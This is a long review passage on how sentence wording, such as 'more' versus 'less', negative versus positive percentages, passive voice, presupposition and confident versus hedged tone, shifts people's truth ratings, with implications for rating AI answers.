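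But reading time accounted for very little of the effect. Skylark used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. About 7 percent of the wording effect passed through reading time in Study 7, and between 7 and 9 percent in Study 8. In both studies, this amounted to less than a twentieth of a point on the seven-point scale. When he removed the fastest and slowest 5 percent of readers, the data were also compatible with reading time contributing nothing.

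These estimates may be too low because reading time is a rough measure of how easy a sentence feels. Some people are interrupted, and others read slowly because they're thinking about what a statement means. This random error makes the share of the effect that passes through reading time look smaller than it is. Still, the studies provide no positive evidence that ease of reading explains most of the effect.

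### Percentages about good and bad outcomes

In *Sad, thus true* (2009), the German psychologist Benjamin Hilbig tested whether people believe a statistic more readily when it is about something bad. According to Pacific Standard's *Sad But True*, he ran two online surveys and a paper questionnaire in which people rated how true each statement was on a four-point scale. In one experiment, half the participants read that 20 percent of German marriages end in divorce within ten years, and the other half read that 80 percent last ten years or longer. People gave the negative versions higher truth ratings in all three experiments. Jaffé and Greifeneder, in *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?* (2019), report Hilbig's effect sizes as d = 0.60 to 0.82.

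In *Good Things Don't Come Easy (to Mind)* (2012), Hilbig tested two explanations for why negative wording makes a statement seem more true. His statements included one that 30 percent of the population of the Dominican Republic "are not reached by vaccination measures", with a positive version that 70 percent are reached. Bad news might make people think harder about a statement and so find it more persuasive, or it might bring supporting evidence to mind faster, which would make the statement feel true. Thinking harder should slow people's answers, while recalling evidence faster should speed them up. Hilbig measured response times in two experiments and varied the delay between reading and judging in a third. All three supported the explanation that evidence comes to mind faster.

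In another paper from 2012, he used a statistical model to separate the effect of knowledge from a general readiness to say "true". According to Jaffé and Greifeneder's summary, the negative wording made people readier to say "true", and this effect did not reflect any difference in what they knew.

### What people expected the number to be

Jaffé and Greifeneder, two psychologists at the University of Basel, expected to find the same effect with new statements. They wrote eight pairs about German-speaking women, mostly on health, and asked 182 students to judge either the positive or the negative versions. Instead, the students judged more of the positive statements true, 56 percent compared with 50 percent of the negative ones.

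To find out why, Jaffé and Greifeneder asked 81 other students to estimate the percentages themselves. These are the four pairs with the largest differences in truth judgements:

| Statement | Stated | Estimated | Judged it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who die from cardiovascular diseases | 40% | 23% | 27% |
| Women who do not | 60% | 60% | 68% |
| Young women who binge-drink | 35% | 16% | 19% |
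| Young women who only drink moderately | 65% | 57% | 62% |
| Women who call their health bad or very bad | 7% | 20% | 57% |
| Women who call it good or very good | 93% | 67% | 35% |
| Single mothers who depend on welfare benefits | 26% | 31% | 74% |
| Single mothers who do not need them | 74% | 47% | 42% |

In all four pairs, and in six of the eight pairs overall, more people believed the version whose percentage was closer to the estimate. For example, people expected 60 percent of women not to die from cardiovascular diseases. The positive version gave the same figure, and 68 percent of readers called it true. The negative version gave 40 percent when people expected 23, and only 27 percent called it true. The two statements are equivalent, but people's estimates add up to about 84 percent instead of 100. Ratings can therefore differ because people's expectations for the two versions are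 inconsistent, and not because one version is good news and the other bad.

Some of the pairs also fail the entailment check. A woman who never drinks doesn't binge-drink, but she doesn't "only drink moderately" either. The students' estimates for the two groups of drinkers leave 27 percent of young women in neither. Similarly, neither health statement covers women who would call their health "fair". The estimates can't prove that readers noticed these gaps, since even the estimates for the cardiovascular disease pair, which are exact complements, added up to 16 points less than 100. But the drinking pair produced the largest difference, 43 points, and part of that difference may be a correct response to two different claims.

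Jaffé and Greifeneder then set the percentages in the negative statements about 13 points below what people had estimated, and changed those in the positive statements to match. This time, 114 new participants judged 55 percent of the negative statements true and 43 percent of the positive ones, so the preference for the negative version returned. They concluded that people believe a negative statement more readily when the bad thing is rarer than they expected.

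But that experiment couldn't prove it, because changing one percentage also changes its complement. The new statement that 10 percent of women die from cardiovascular diseases was 13 points below the estimate, while the matching positive statement that 90 percent do not was 30 points above it. People might have rejected the positive statement simply because its number was further from what they expected.

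To deal with this problem, the researchers ran a fourth study, with 234 people, in which the positive and negative statements were no longer complementary. They moved each percentage one standard deviation up or down from its own estimate, so that both kinds of statement were about equally surprising. People judged 57 percent of the negative statements true when the bad thing was rarer than expected, and 45 percent when it was more common. For positive statements, the figures were 54 and 55 percent, so the direction made little difference. Overall, there was no reliable difference between positive and negative wording.

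Jaffé and Greifeneder suggest that people like to learn that the world is better than they thought, and so want to believe it. Their explanation is speculative, because they didn't measure how the statements made people feel. It also doesn't explain why a positive statement with a surprisingly high number, which is good news too, gained no credibility.

### Statements about home and abroad

The same researchers next studied psychological distance in *Negative Is True Here and Now* (2020). They started from a theory that people give more weight to the good side of things that seem far away. If the theory is right, the preference for negative statistics should weaken when the statistics are about another country.

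Their first study used 20 of Hilbig's statements, slightly adjusted, with 58 participants. People judged 56 percent of the negative statements true and 44 percent of the positive ones, and the country's distance made no difference to the gap. But for 4 of the 10 statements about Germany, the participants' own country, people didn't favour the negative version. The researchers then tested 81 new people on five statements about Germany for which the first group had favoured the negative version and five about distant countries for which it hadn't. The new participants judged the negative version true more often than the positive one for Germany (55 percent against 33) and less often for distant countries (45 against 57). This is weak evidence about the effect of distance, since the researchers had picked the statements because they showed roughly this pattern.

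Because of that problem, the researchers designed and preregistered a much stricter third study. They found 56 statistics that were similar in Germany and Ireland, and used the same number for both countries. The 134 participants all lived in Germany. Half read statements about Germany and half read statements about Ireland. Each person saw 28 positive and 28 negative statements.

The third study in *Negative Is True Here and Now* also corrects a weakness in the second, where the negative version had the smaller number in 9 of the 10 statements. Hilbig's examples about divorce and vaccination have the same pattern, with 20 and 30 percent in the negative versions and 80 and 70 percent in the positive ones. If people find small percentages easier to believe, for whatever reason, they will seem to prefer bad news. The third study divided the negative statements equally among four ranges of percentages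 (below 25, 25 to 49, and so on up to 100), so that neither version had the smaller number more often.

With this balanced set, the overall preference for negative statements disappeared. On average, people judged 17.1 of the 28 negative statements and 17.4 of the 28 positive ones true. For Germany, they judged the negative version true slightly more often, 65 percent to 62, a difference chance could easily produce. For Ireland, they judged the positive version true more often, 62 percent to 58.

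The difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = .028), as the researchers had predicted, so distance may matter. But a second analysis, which allowed for differences between statements as well as between people, found no reliable preference in either country. The researchers also point out that Germans may simply think well of Ireland. The study's strongest evidence is that people have no general preference for negative statistics, at least with these 56 statistics.

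### Bad news or the word "not"

A statistic can be negative because it describes something bad, because it contains a negation, or both. "Are divorced" describes something bad without a negation, while "are not reached by vaccination measures" does both. In *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* (2021), Jaffé and Greifeneder separated the two in five studies and found some evidence that both affect whether people judge a statistic to be true, though negation had the more stable effect.

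In *Negated and thus true?*, an article for the University of Basel, Kern (2022) explains the design with three statements about German women: 39 percent are satisfied with their appearance, 61 percent are unsatisfied, and 61 percent are "not satisfied". People were especially likely to believe the version with "not". Jaffé thinks this is because there are more ways of being not satisfied than of being satisfied. In follow-up studies, people read about women who were satisfied to different degrees and decided which statement fitted each woman. They more often put women who were only partly or sometimes satisfied under "not satisfied".

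A woman who doesn't care about her appearance either way is not satisfied with it, but she isn't unsatisfied. So "61 percent are not satisfied" is the exact complement of "39 percent are satisfied", while "61 percent are unsatisfied" is a stronger claim that could be false when the other two are true. People may therefore have good reason to prefer the version with "not". But a researcher who uses "not" to keep the claim the same also adds a word that seems to raise truth ratings by itself, as in the corrected rewrite of the commuter survey. The Basel studies were in German, and Jaffé says that results could differ in other languages.

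### Political messages and news

If people do tend to believe negative statistics, they may have learned to do so because politicians and advertisers usually present good numbers, while news reports concentrate on problems. According to *Trusting the Facts* (Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022), Koch and Peter tested this idea in 2017 by asking people to guess whether statistical statements came from a political speech or a news report. People tended to assign positive statements to speeches and negative ones to the news. Koch and Peter also found that positive wording could reduce both trust in the politician and belief in the message, because readers felt that someone was trying to persuade them.

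Lindgren and colleagues then ran the largest of these experiments. They wrote a positive and a negative version of each of 15 true statistics about climate change, vaccination and immigration. They showed all 15 to a panel of Swedes, choosing the version at random each time, and analysed 39,811 ratings from 2,726 people. Participants rated how credible they found each statistic, how much they trusted it and how far they thought it was correct, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The score mixes perceived truth with credibility, but the three answers were so closely related that separating them would probably have changed little.

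The negative versions scored 0.10 higher on average. That is 0.6 of a point on the original seven-point scale, about the same as Skylark's shift from "less" to "more".

Lindgren and colleagues told half the participants that the statistics came from the news media, to test whether people treat bad news as a sign of a trustworthy source. If negative wording works by suggesting a news source, it should matter less once people know the source. The gap did shrink, but only from 0.11 to 0.10, and people's trust in the news did not affect this change. The researchers note that they named no particular outlet and that a less trusted source, such as a politician, might have had a stronger effect. Even so, the result gives little support for the idea that people prefer negative statistics mainly because they sound like news.

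People's existing opinions mattered much more. The researchers had measured these beforehand, so they could work out whether the positive or negative versions suited each person better. A vaccine sceptic, for instance, would prefer a statistic about the cancers that a vaccine fails to prevent. The gap was 0.19 among people whose views fitted the negative versions well (the 10th percentile) and 0.02 among those whose views fitted the positive versions well (the 90th percentile). An average wording effect from one group of raters may therefore not apply to a group with different politics, even if both read the same sentences.

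Some of the gap may come from the statements themselves. In one pair, translated into English, one statement was that about 25 percent of animal and plant species are "under threat of extinction" and the other was that about 75 percent are "under no threat of extinction". "No threat" sounds absolute, so a reader who thinks that many of the remaining species face some lesser danger could accept the first statement and reject the second.

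### Where the effects disappeared

The effect of reversing a comparison can also depend on the size of the difference it describes. Skylark reports that Bruckmüller and colleagues (2017) studied statements about whether inequality is legitimate, including some about the pay of temporary and permanent workers. When temporary workers received only slightly less, it mattered little whether a statement said that they got less or that permanent workers got more.

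| Usual preference | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "More" over "less" | Statements about the land needed to produce foods | No effect in two studies |
| "More" over "less" | A small gap between the groups compared | Little effect |
| Negative over positive percentage | Eight new statements about women in German-speaking countries | Reversed, 50% against 56% |
| Negative over positive percentage | The bad thing is more common than people expect | Negative statements lost their advantage |
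| Negative over positive percentage | 56 statistics with small and large numbers balanced | No overall effect |
| Negative over positive percentage | The same statistics, presented as facts about Ireland | Slightly reversed |
| Negative over positive percentage | Readers' opinions fit the positive version | Shrank from 0.10 to 0.02 |

Skylark admits that nobody can yet predict which comparisons will show the effect, and the table suggests the same is true of percentages. So researchers can't correct the ratings of an AI model's answers by subtracting an average effect from these studies. They have to measure the effect with the kinds of claims the model makes.

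### Why the two preferences can coexist

People's preference for "more" over "less" needn't conflict with their preference for "are not reached" over "are reached", because "less" doesn't mean that something is bad. It can be favourable, as in "Brandt is less corrupt than Alvarez", and "more" can be unfavourable, as in "Alvarez is more corrupt than Brandt". Hoorens and Bruckmüller found much the same preference for "more" with desirable and undesirable traits, so it doesn't seem to be a preference for good news.

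Reversing a comparison swaps the order of the two items and replaces one short word, while taking the complement of a percentage changes both the number and the group of people it describes. As the Basel estimates show, the new number can be much closer to readers' expectations than the old one, or much further away.

Both preferences could have a similar cause. Hoorens and Bruckmüller think "more" makes a sentence easier to read, while Hilbig thinks bad news brings evidence to mind more easily. If ease increases belief, it could favour "more" in one experiment and bad news in the other. But an explanation this flexible could fit almost any result unless researchers measure ease separately from belief.

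None of these experiments varied both things at once, but it would be simple to do. If every service is either late or on time, these four sentences make the same claim about how often each happens:

- "Trains run late more often than buses."
- "Buses run late less often than trains."
- "Buses run on time more often than trains."
- "Trains run on time less often than buses."

The first and third sentences use "more", and the first and second are about lateness. If people favour sentences that use "more" and sentences about bad outcomes, and the two preferences add up, they should rate the first sentence most accurate and the fourth least accurate.

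## Active, passive and shifted emphasis

Changing a sentence from active to passive mostly reorders it, keeping its main words and numbers. "The guitarist pushed the singer" begins with the *agent*, the person who acts, and "The singer was pushed by the guitarist" begins with the *patient*, the person acted on. The passive can also omit the guitarist, but if it keeps the by-phrase, both sentences describe the same push. They differ in which person they seem to be about, which is part of what cognitive linguists call construal.

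People sometimes mix up who did what to whom in a passive sentence, and a rater who does that is judging a different claim. The evidence on passives comes from experiments on comprehension and reading time, in which participants didn't have to judge whether sentences were true.

### Who did what to whom

In *The misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences* (2003), the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira played people spoken sentences and asked them to name either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". Some sentences described likely events, such as a dog biting a man, and others reversed the roles. She used actives, passives, clefts that put the do-er first ("It was the dog that bit the man") and clefts that put the acted-on first ("It was the man that the dog bit").

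Cutter, Paterson and Filik summarise her three experiments in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*. When the agent came first, people answered correctly about 96 percent of the time, whether or not the event was likely. When the patient came first, accuracy was about 86 percent for likely events and 72 percent for unlikely ones. People who answered wrongly after hearing that the dog was bitten by the man tended to report that the dog did the biting.

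Ferreira proposes that listeners use two shortcuts alongside a full grammatical analysis. One is to take the first noun as the agent, and the other is to pick the more plausible event. In "The dog was bitten by the man", both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Listeners usually follow the grammatical analysis anyway, which is why most answers were right. The rarity of a sentence structure can't alone explain the errors, because people understood agent-first clefts as well as ordinary actives, although such clefts are much less common.

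Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with 24 of the original sentences and analysed the answers of 72 people. After hearing, for example, "The angler was caught by the fish", a participant saw "Catcher = fish?" or a similar question on a screen and pressed yes or no. These were the percentages of correct answers:

| Sentence | Questions about the agent | Questions about the patient |
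|---|---|---|
| Active, likely ("The angler caught the fish") | 99.5 | 78 |
| Active, unlikely ("The fish caught the angler") | 91 | 77 |
| Passive, likely ("The fish was caught by the angler") | 90 | 83 |
| Passive, unlikely ("The angler was caught by the fish") | 74 | 75 |

People were wrong about the agent of an unlikely passive sentence 26 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 16 points from likely to unlikely passives and by 8.5 points from likely to unlikely actives, but unlike in Ferreira's experiments, the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. When the question was about the patient, neither voice nor likelihood had a reliable effect.

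Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae, in *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes*, also found more errors with implausible passives such as "The doctor was treated by the patient". In *Examining The Competing Interpretations Hypothesis in the Comprehension of Noncanonical Structures*, Chantavarin (2021) ran two experiments on how plausible the event with the roles swapped has to be. Misreadings became more common as the swapped event became more plausible, but only when it was more plausible than the event in the sentence.

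### Quick to read, harder to answer questions about

If readers of a passive sentence first mistake who did the action and then correct themselves, they should slow down. Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019) looked for this slowdown in four experiments, reported in *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember*. Participants pressed a key to reveal a sentence one word at a time, then answered a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers had checked that swapping the roles made no reliable difference to how plausible the events were.

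In all four experiments, people read passives faster than actives at the verb or just after it. Paolazzi and colleagues think this is because "was" helps readers predict what comes next. In a collection of American English texts, a verb came next 92 percent of the time after an opening noun phrase and "was", compared with 66 percent after an opening noun phrase alone.

The answers were less favourable to passives:

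| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after passives | Correct after actives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 85.7% | 83.3% (no reliable difference) |
| 2 | 24 | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 60 | Lower than after actives | Higher than after passives |
| 4 | 96 | 79.8% | 85.4% |

Experiment 1 used only verbs for events, such as "push", and Experiment 2 used only verbs for mental states, such as "love". This doesn't seem to explain their different results, because in the last two experiments the passive lowered accuracy by a similar amount for both kinds of verb. Those two experiments asked only about who did what to whom, while some questions in Experiment 1 were about other details, so Experiment 1 may have been a weaker test.

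Paolazzi and colleagues conclude that people understand a passive when they read it, but find it harder to remember or to use when answering a question. Their evidence about memory is weak. In Experiment 4, people with lower scores on a working memory test had a larger gap between actives and passives, but the absolute correlation was only 0.20 and barely significant (p = .047). A second type of analysis didn't find that memory scores affected accuracy.

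The difference between misreading a sentence and later forgetting who did what matters for ratings, because an AI answer normally stays on the screen. A rater who has forgotten can look again, but one who misread the sentence has no reason to.

Cutter and colleagues tested this without asking people about roles. Their 60 younger and 60 older participants read sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by "Afterwards, the king rode back to his castle". Readers who had swapped the roles would have found the second sentence sensible. But participants seemed to interpret the passive version the same way as the agent-first version, "It was the peasant that executed the king", and age made no difference.

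Recordings of brain activity suggest, by contrast, that at least some misreadings happen before anyone asks a question. In *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky had 159 people read German clauses in which the object came first, some of them about unlikely events such as a surfer attacking a shark. When people later answered correctly, their brains had shown a stronger response of a kind researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence. When they answered incorrectly, there was no such increase, as if they had read about a shark attacking a surfer. German object-first clauses aren't passives, though, so the two studies may not conflict.

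### How much depends on the task

How much more often people misread passives than actives varies greatly with the task. Cutter and colleagues describe 2013 experiments in which Gibson and others showed people sentences such as "The girl was kicked by the ball" and asked, "Did the girl kick something/someone?" In three experiments, people misread passives only 1.8, 4.1 and 2.8 percentage points more often than actives.

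Even a small change to the question can affect how many errors people make. Bader and Meng (2021), in *Processing noncanonical sentences*, tested German sentences that put the object first, such as one that said a striker had fouled a defender but named the defender first. The 62 participants whose questions mentioned both roles ("Who fouled someone?" or "Who did someone foul?") made many errors, while 32 others whose questions mentioned only one role ("Who fouled?" or "Who was fouled?") made few. Bader and Meng suspect that people had understood the sentences correctly and made their mistakes while searching their memory for the answer. Riven (2017), in *The Metalinguistic Buffer Effect*, had also proposed that people make the errors with passives after they have understood the sentence, when they make a judgement about roles.

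In 2018, Bader and Meng asked people to decide quickly whether a sentence was plausible. If people had misread "The dog was bitten by the man" as a dog biting a man, they should have called it plausible. According to Cutter and colleagues, participants were highly accurate with every kind of sentence. *The source of misinterpretation effects*, by Weiss, Bader and Meng, later compared this task directly with naming the agent or patient, using eye tracking with 32 German readers. Word order and plausibility affected accuracy much more when people named the roles than when they judged plausibility. The sentence stayed visible throughout, so naming the roles was difficult even when people could reread it.

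People can also handle the passive without knowing what a verb means. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught participants an invented verb, "blork", using only active sentences. In one experiment, things that are typically white could blork things that are typically red, and in another, buildings could blork vehicles. Participants dragged a noun into one of two blanks in a sentence and received feedback, continuing until they got at least 90 percent right in a block of 12. They then did the same task without feedback on 40 active and 40 passive sentences.

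Voice had no reliable effect on accuracy in either experiment. The data favoured a statistical model that ignored voice over one that took account of it, by a factor of 16 in the first experiment and 5 in the second. However, the language models that Wilson and Frank tested on the same verbs did worse with passives.

The people in this study had an easier task than Ferreira's listeners, because the sentence stayed in front of them and an invented verb doesn't bring a more familiar event to mind. They were also a selected group. Wilson and Frank excluded 16 people from the first experiment and 22 from the second, mostly for not learning the active pattern well enough, which left 40 in each. The result shows that people can match the roles in an active and a passive sentence, but not that raters always will.

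### From a misreading to a wrong rating

Suppose an AI assistant gives this gardening advice: "Ladybirds are eaten by aphids, so releasing some in spring will protect your roses." The first half is false, because ladybirds eat aphids. A rater who knows this could still mark the statement as accurate by misreading it with the roles swapped. The advice about roses makes that misreading more likely, since it makes sense only if ladybirds eat aphids.

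The active version, "Aphids eat ladybirds", puts the wrong agent first, where it should be easier to notice. To see how large the wording effect could be, suppose that every rater knows what ladybirds eat, and rates either version 0 if they read it correctly and 100 if they swap the roles. If they made errors as often as Christianson and colleagues' listeners did when asked about the agent, the passive would average 26 and the active 9, a wording effect of 17 points. If passives added only as many errors as in the experiments by Gibson and others, the effect would be about 2 to 4 points.

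The smaller figure is probably more realistic for raters who can see the text. Judging a statement's accuracy seems closer to judging an event's plausibility than to naming an agent from memory, and people were good at judging plausibility. But none of these experiments asked people to rate truth, which is different from plausibility.

Misreading can also lower a rating. "The police dog was bitten by the suspect" may accurately summarise a news report, but a rater who thinks it means the dog bit the suspect will mark it wrong after checking the report. Chantavarin's results suggest this is less likely with ordinary claims in which either party could have done the action, such as "Brandt was outpolled by Alvarez", although Paolazzi and colleagues found errors even when both events were equally plausible.

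### The King of France

Voice may affect a truth judgement even when nobody confuses the roles. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed a case of this in *Identifying Reference and Truth-Values* (1964):

- "The King of France visited the exhibition."
- "The exhibition was visited by the King of France."

France has no king, so neither "The King of France visited the exhibition" nor "The exhibition was visited by the King of France" is true. Strawson nevertheless thought the passive seems plainly false, whereas the active can leave people feeling that the question of its truth doesn't arise. His explanation was that we assess a statement as information about its topic. The active is about the King of France, who doesn't exist, so there is nothing for it to be right or wrong about. The passive is about the exhibition, which does exist, and we could check its list of visitors and find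 no king among them.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that a sentence about "the King of France" asserts, among other things, that there is one. On his view, both sentences are false. Strawson held that such a sentence normally presupposes the king's existence rather than asserting it. They disagreed about whether a sentence with a failed presupposition is false or neither true nor false, but neither view makes one of the two sentences true and the other untrue.

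A later explanation relies less on word order. In *Would You Believe It? The King of France Is Back!* (2004), the linguist Kai von Fintel argued that people call such a sentence false when they can reject it for a reason that doesn't depend on the missing king. "The King of France is sitting in that chair" seems false because anyone can look at the chair. If he is right, the active sentence about the exhibition should also seem false, at least to a reader who thinks of checking the visitors.

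Unlike the research on passives, experiments on sentences of this kind have measured truth judgements. In *Experimenting with the King of France* (Abrusán and Szendrői, 2013), people could answer "true", "false" or "can't say". Their answers depended on both the topic of the sentence and whether it could be checked, which gives some support to each explanation. *False but Slow* (Schwarz, 2016) also measured how long people took to answer. People tended to judge such sentences false, but more slowly than sentences that were false for ordinary reasons, so the reference to a nonexistent person seems to cause some difficulty even when the verdict is clear.

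An AI answer can contain the same kind of error. "The president of Australia opened the bridge in May" and "The bridge was opened in May by the president of Australia" are both untrue, because Australia has no president. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rater who thinks the active version is neither true nor false might give it 50 and give the passive version 0. Those scores would produce a large wording effect without any disagreement about the facts. A study that includes such sentences should tell raters how to score a statement about someone who doesn't exist.

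### Moses and the Ark

Unlike the raters in that example, people often don't notice that something is wrong. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answered "two", even though they knew that Noah, not Moses, took the animals. This became known as the Moses illusion. It depends on the wrong name being similar to the right one, since hardly anybody would miss the error if the question named Nixon.

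Erickson and Mattson's participants were answering a question, so "two" was not a judgement that anything was true. The question also directed their attention to a number and took for granted that Moses had brought the animals. Brédart and Modolo (1988), in *Moses Strikes Again*, tested whether this emphasis mattered, and they did measure truth judgements. They had people decide whether statements were true or false, and used clefts to move the emphasis:

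- "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark."
- "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark."

People missed the error more often when the sentence emphasized the animals than when it emphasized Moses. The two clefts have different presuppositions, but both statements are untrue, so anyone who knows the story and answers "true" has made a mistake.

The finding fits Strawson's example. In "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark", the error is in the part readers are meant to take for granted, as it is in a sentence whose subject is the King of France. In both cases, moving the error out of that part seems to make the sentence easier to reject. But people know that Moses isn't Noah, while they may be unsure how to judge a sentence about a king who doesn't exist, so only the Moses experiment clearly shows raters making errors.

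AI answers often put facts in the background of a sentence. "It was in 1492 that Magellan reached the Americas" draws a rater's attention to the date, which is correct for Columbus, rather than to the wrong name. Rewording it as "It was Magellan who reached the Americas in 1492" shifts attention to the name.

If more people reject the second sentence, they may be noticing the error more often, or the emphasis may just make them suspicious of any name. A study can distinguish these explanations by including true versions of both sentences, with Columbus in place of Magellan. Suppose 60 percent of raters reject the false statement when the date is emphasised and 80 percent when the name is. If rejections of the true statement also rise by 20 points, from 5 to 25 percent, emphasising the name has made raters more likely to reject a statement whether or not the name is correct. If those rejections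 stay at 5 percent, the emphasis has helped raters find the mistake.

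## Confident, hedged and general wording in AI answers

An AI answer can present a finding as a general fact, as a past result or as a mere possibility:

- General: "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks."
- Past tense: "Statins reduced the risk of heart attacks."
- Hedged: "Statins might reduce the risk of heart attacks."

These three sentences make different claims, so they aren't strict rewrites of one another. The past-tense sentence could be true of the patients in one trial even if statins did nothing for anyone else, and the hedged sentence leaves open whether statins work at all. Raters who score the three differently may therefore be right. Adding "definitely" to the general sentence comes closer to a strict rewrite, because both versions are false if statins don't work, but the new version expresses more certainty.

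Experiments on confident and hedged wording can't isolate the effect of wording, but they are still useful because several of them used AI answers, unlike the experiments on comparisons, percentages and the passive voice.

### Answers written to sound assertive

In an early experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and some outputs had no added instruction. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, then checked 1,500 outputs for errors.

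The researchers also checked 300 of the outputs themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. This is how often each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused to help:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often. The researchers conclude that people trust assertive answers more and miss more of their mistakes. Complex language alone doesn't seem to have the same effect, since it didn't significantly change how often crowdworkers reported factual errors.

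One problem is that the instructions changed the content of the models' answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. With the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 percent. The assertive answers may have contained errors that were harder to find, such as a wrong quantity in a recipe, which crowdworkers could have missed more often whatever the tone.

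The experts were also the researchers themselves, who knew what they expected to find and could see how assertive each answer sounded. They acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Their percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain why the gap between researchers and crowdworkers was wider for assertive answers than for ordinary ones. The contrast between assertive and cautious answers is stronger evidence, but those answers also differed most in content.

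Assertiveness was also strongly correlated with ratings of overall quality (r = 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more confident. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on people's preferences using RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

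Asking raters to score several qualities of an answer separately may not be enough to make them notice errors. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, created deliberately flawed answers and found that evaluators rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Separate scores made language models better evaluators, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations.

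### Changing the tone and planting the errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoided the main problems in the earlier experiment. They planted the errors themselves, so they didn't have to rely on their own judgement to find them. They changed the tone by swapping particular words rather than asking a model to write a new answer. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" or "it is evident that".

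Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's explanation of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

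Compared with neutral wording, confident wording made people less likely to report an error. The coefficient was −0.49 in a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no answer change:

change in odds = e^(−0.49) ≈ 0.61

If half the readers of a neutral explanation reported an error, an odds ratio of 0.61 would mean that about 38 percent reported one when the wording was confident. Tone made almost no difference to agreement or trust, so researchers who measured only those two would have concluded that confident wording was harmless.

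People reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations, and the estimate for tone isn't specific to flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports, so the drop in reported errors may overstate how many more errors people missed. The same problem applies to the statements about Magellan and Columbus.

The kind of error mattered more than the tone. People noticed 69 percent of the contradictions and 66 percent of the invented details, but only 39 percent of the omissions. The explanations concerned moral questions, so tone may not have the same effect on a rater checking a date or a vote count.

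### Estimating whether an answer is correct

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested perceived accuracy more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a question was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects or short trivia questions.

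In one set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. Both the expressed confidence and the length affected people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. The answer stayed the same across versions, but the model wrote each explanation separately, so the versions could also give different reasons.

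Hedging also helped people when it reflected how likely an answer was to be right. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which is a rough guide to whether that answer is correct. When the wording of explanations matched these probabilities, people estimated the model's accuracy more accurately and got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied both the confidence and the detail of AI responses. The AI was always right in the fact-checking task, so the task can show whether confident wording persuades people, but not whether it leads them to accept wrong answers.

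Showing uncertainty can make people agree with an AI more, depending on how it is shown. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's output. People agreed with the AI more when individual tokens (words or pieces of words) were marked. Marking the output as a whole did not have that effect, but it made people less confident in their own final answers. These results concern how people rely on an AI when making decisions, which may differ from how they rate its accuracy.

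### General claims, past results and "might"

Generics are general statements without a word such as "some" or "most". Language models often use them when they summarise research, even where the original text was more careful. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied generic, past-tense and hedged wording. They took 18 conclusions from recent articles in psychology and medicine journals and wrote each in all three forms.

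The participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person read all 18 conclusions, six in each form, and rated each from 1 to 5 on how credible it was, how widely it applied and how likely they were to engage with it further. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and 50 from DeepSeek-V3.1.

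On average, people and models rated past-tense conclusions 0.05 points more credible than general ones, and hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about 1 and 3.5 percent of the scale, whereas reversing a comparison in the studies of "more" and "less" moved ratings by 8 to 10 percent. The wording had a larger effect on how widely people thought a finding applied. Compared with general wording, the past tense lowered those ratings by 0.36 points and hedging lowered them by 0.30.

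The groups differed from each other much more than the wordings did. This table shows how each group rated the general claims compared with laypeople, in points on the five-point scale:

| Group | Credibility | How widely the claim applies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.24 | −0.48 |
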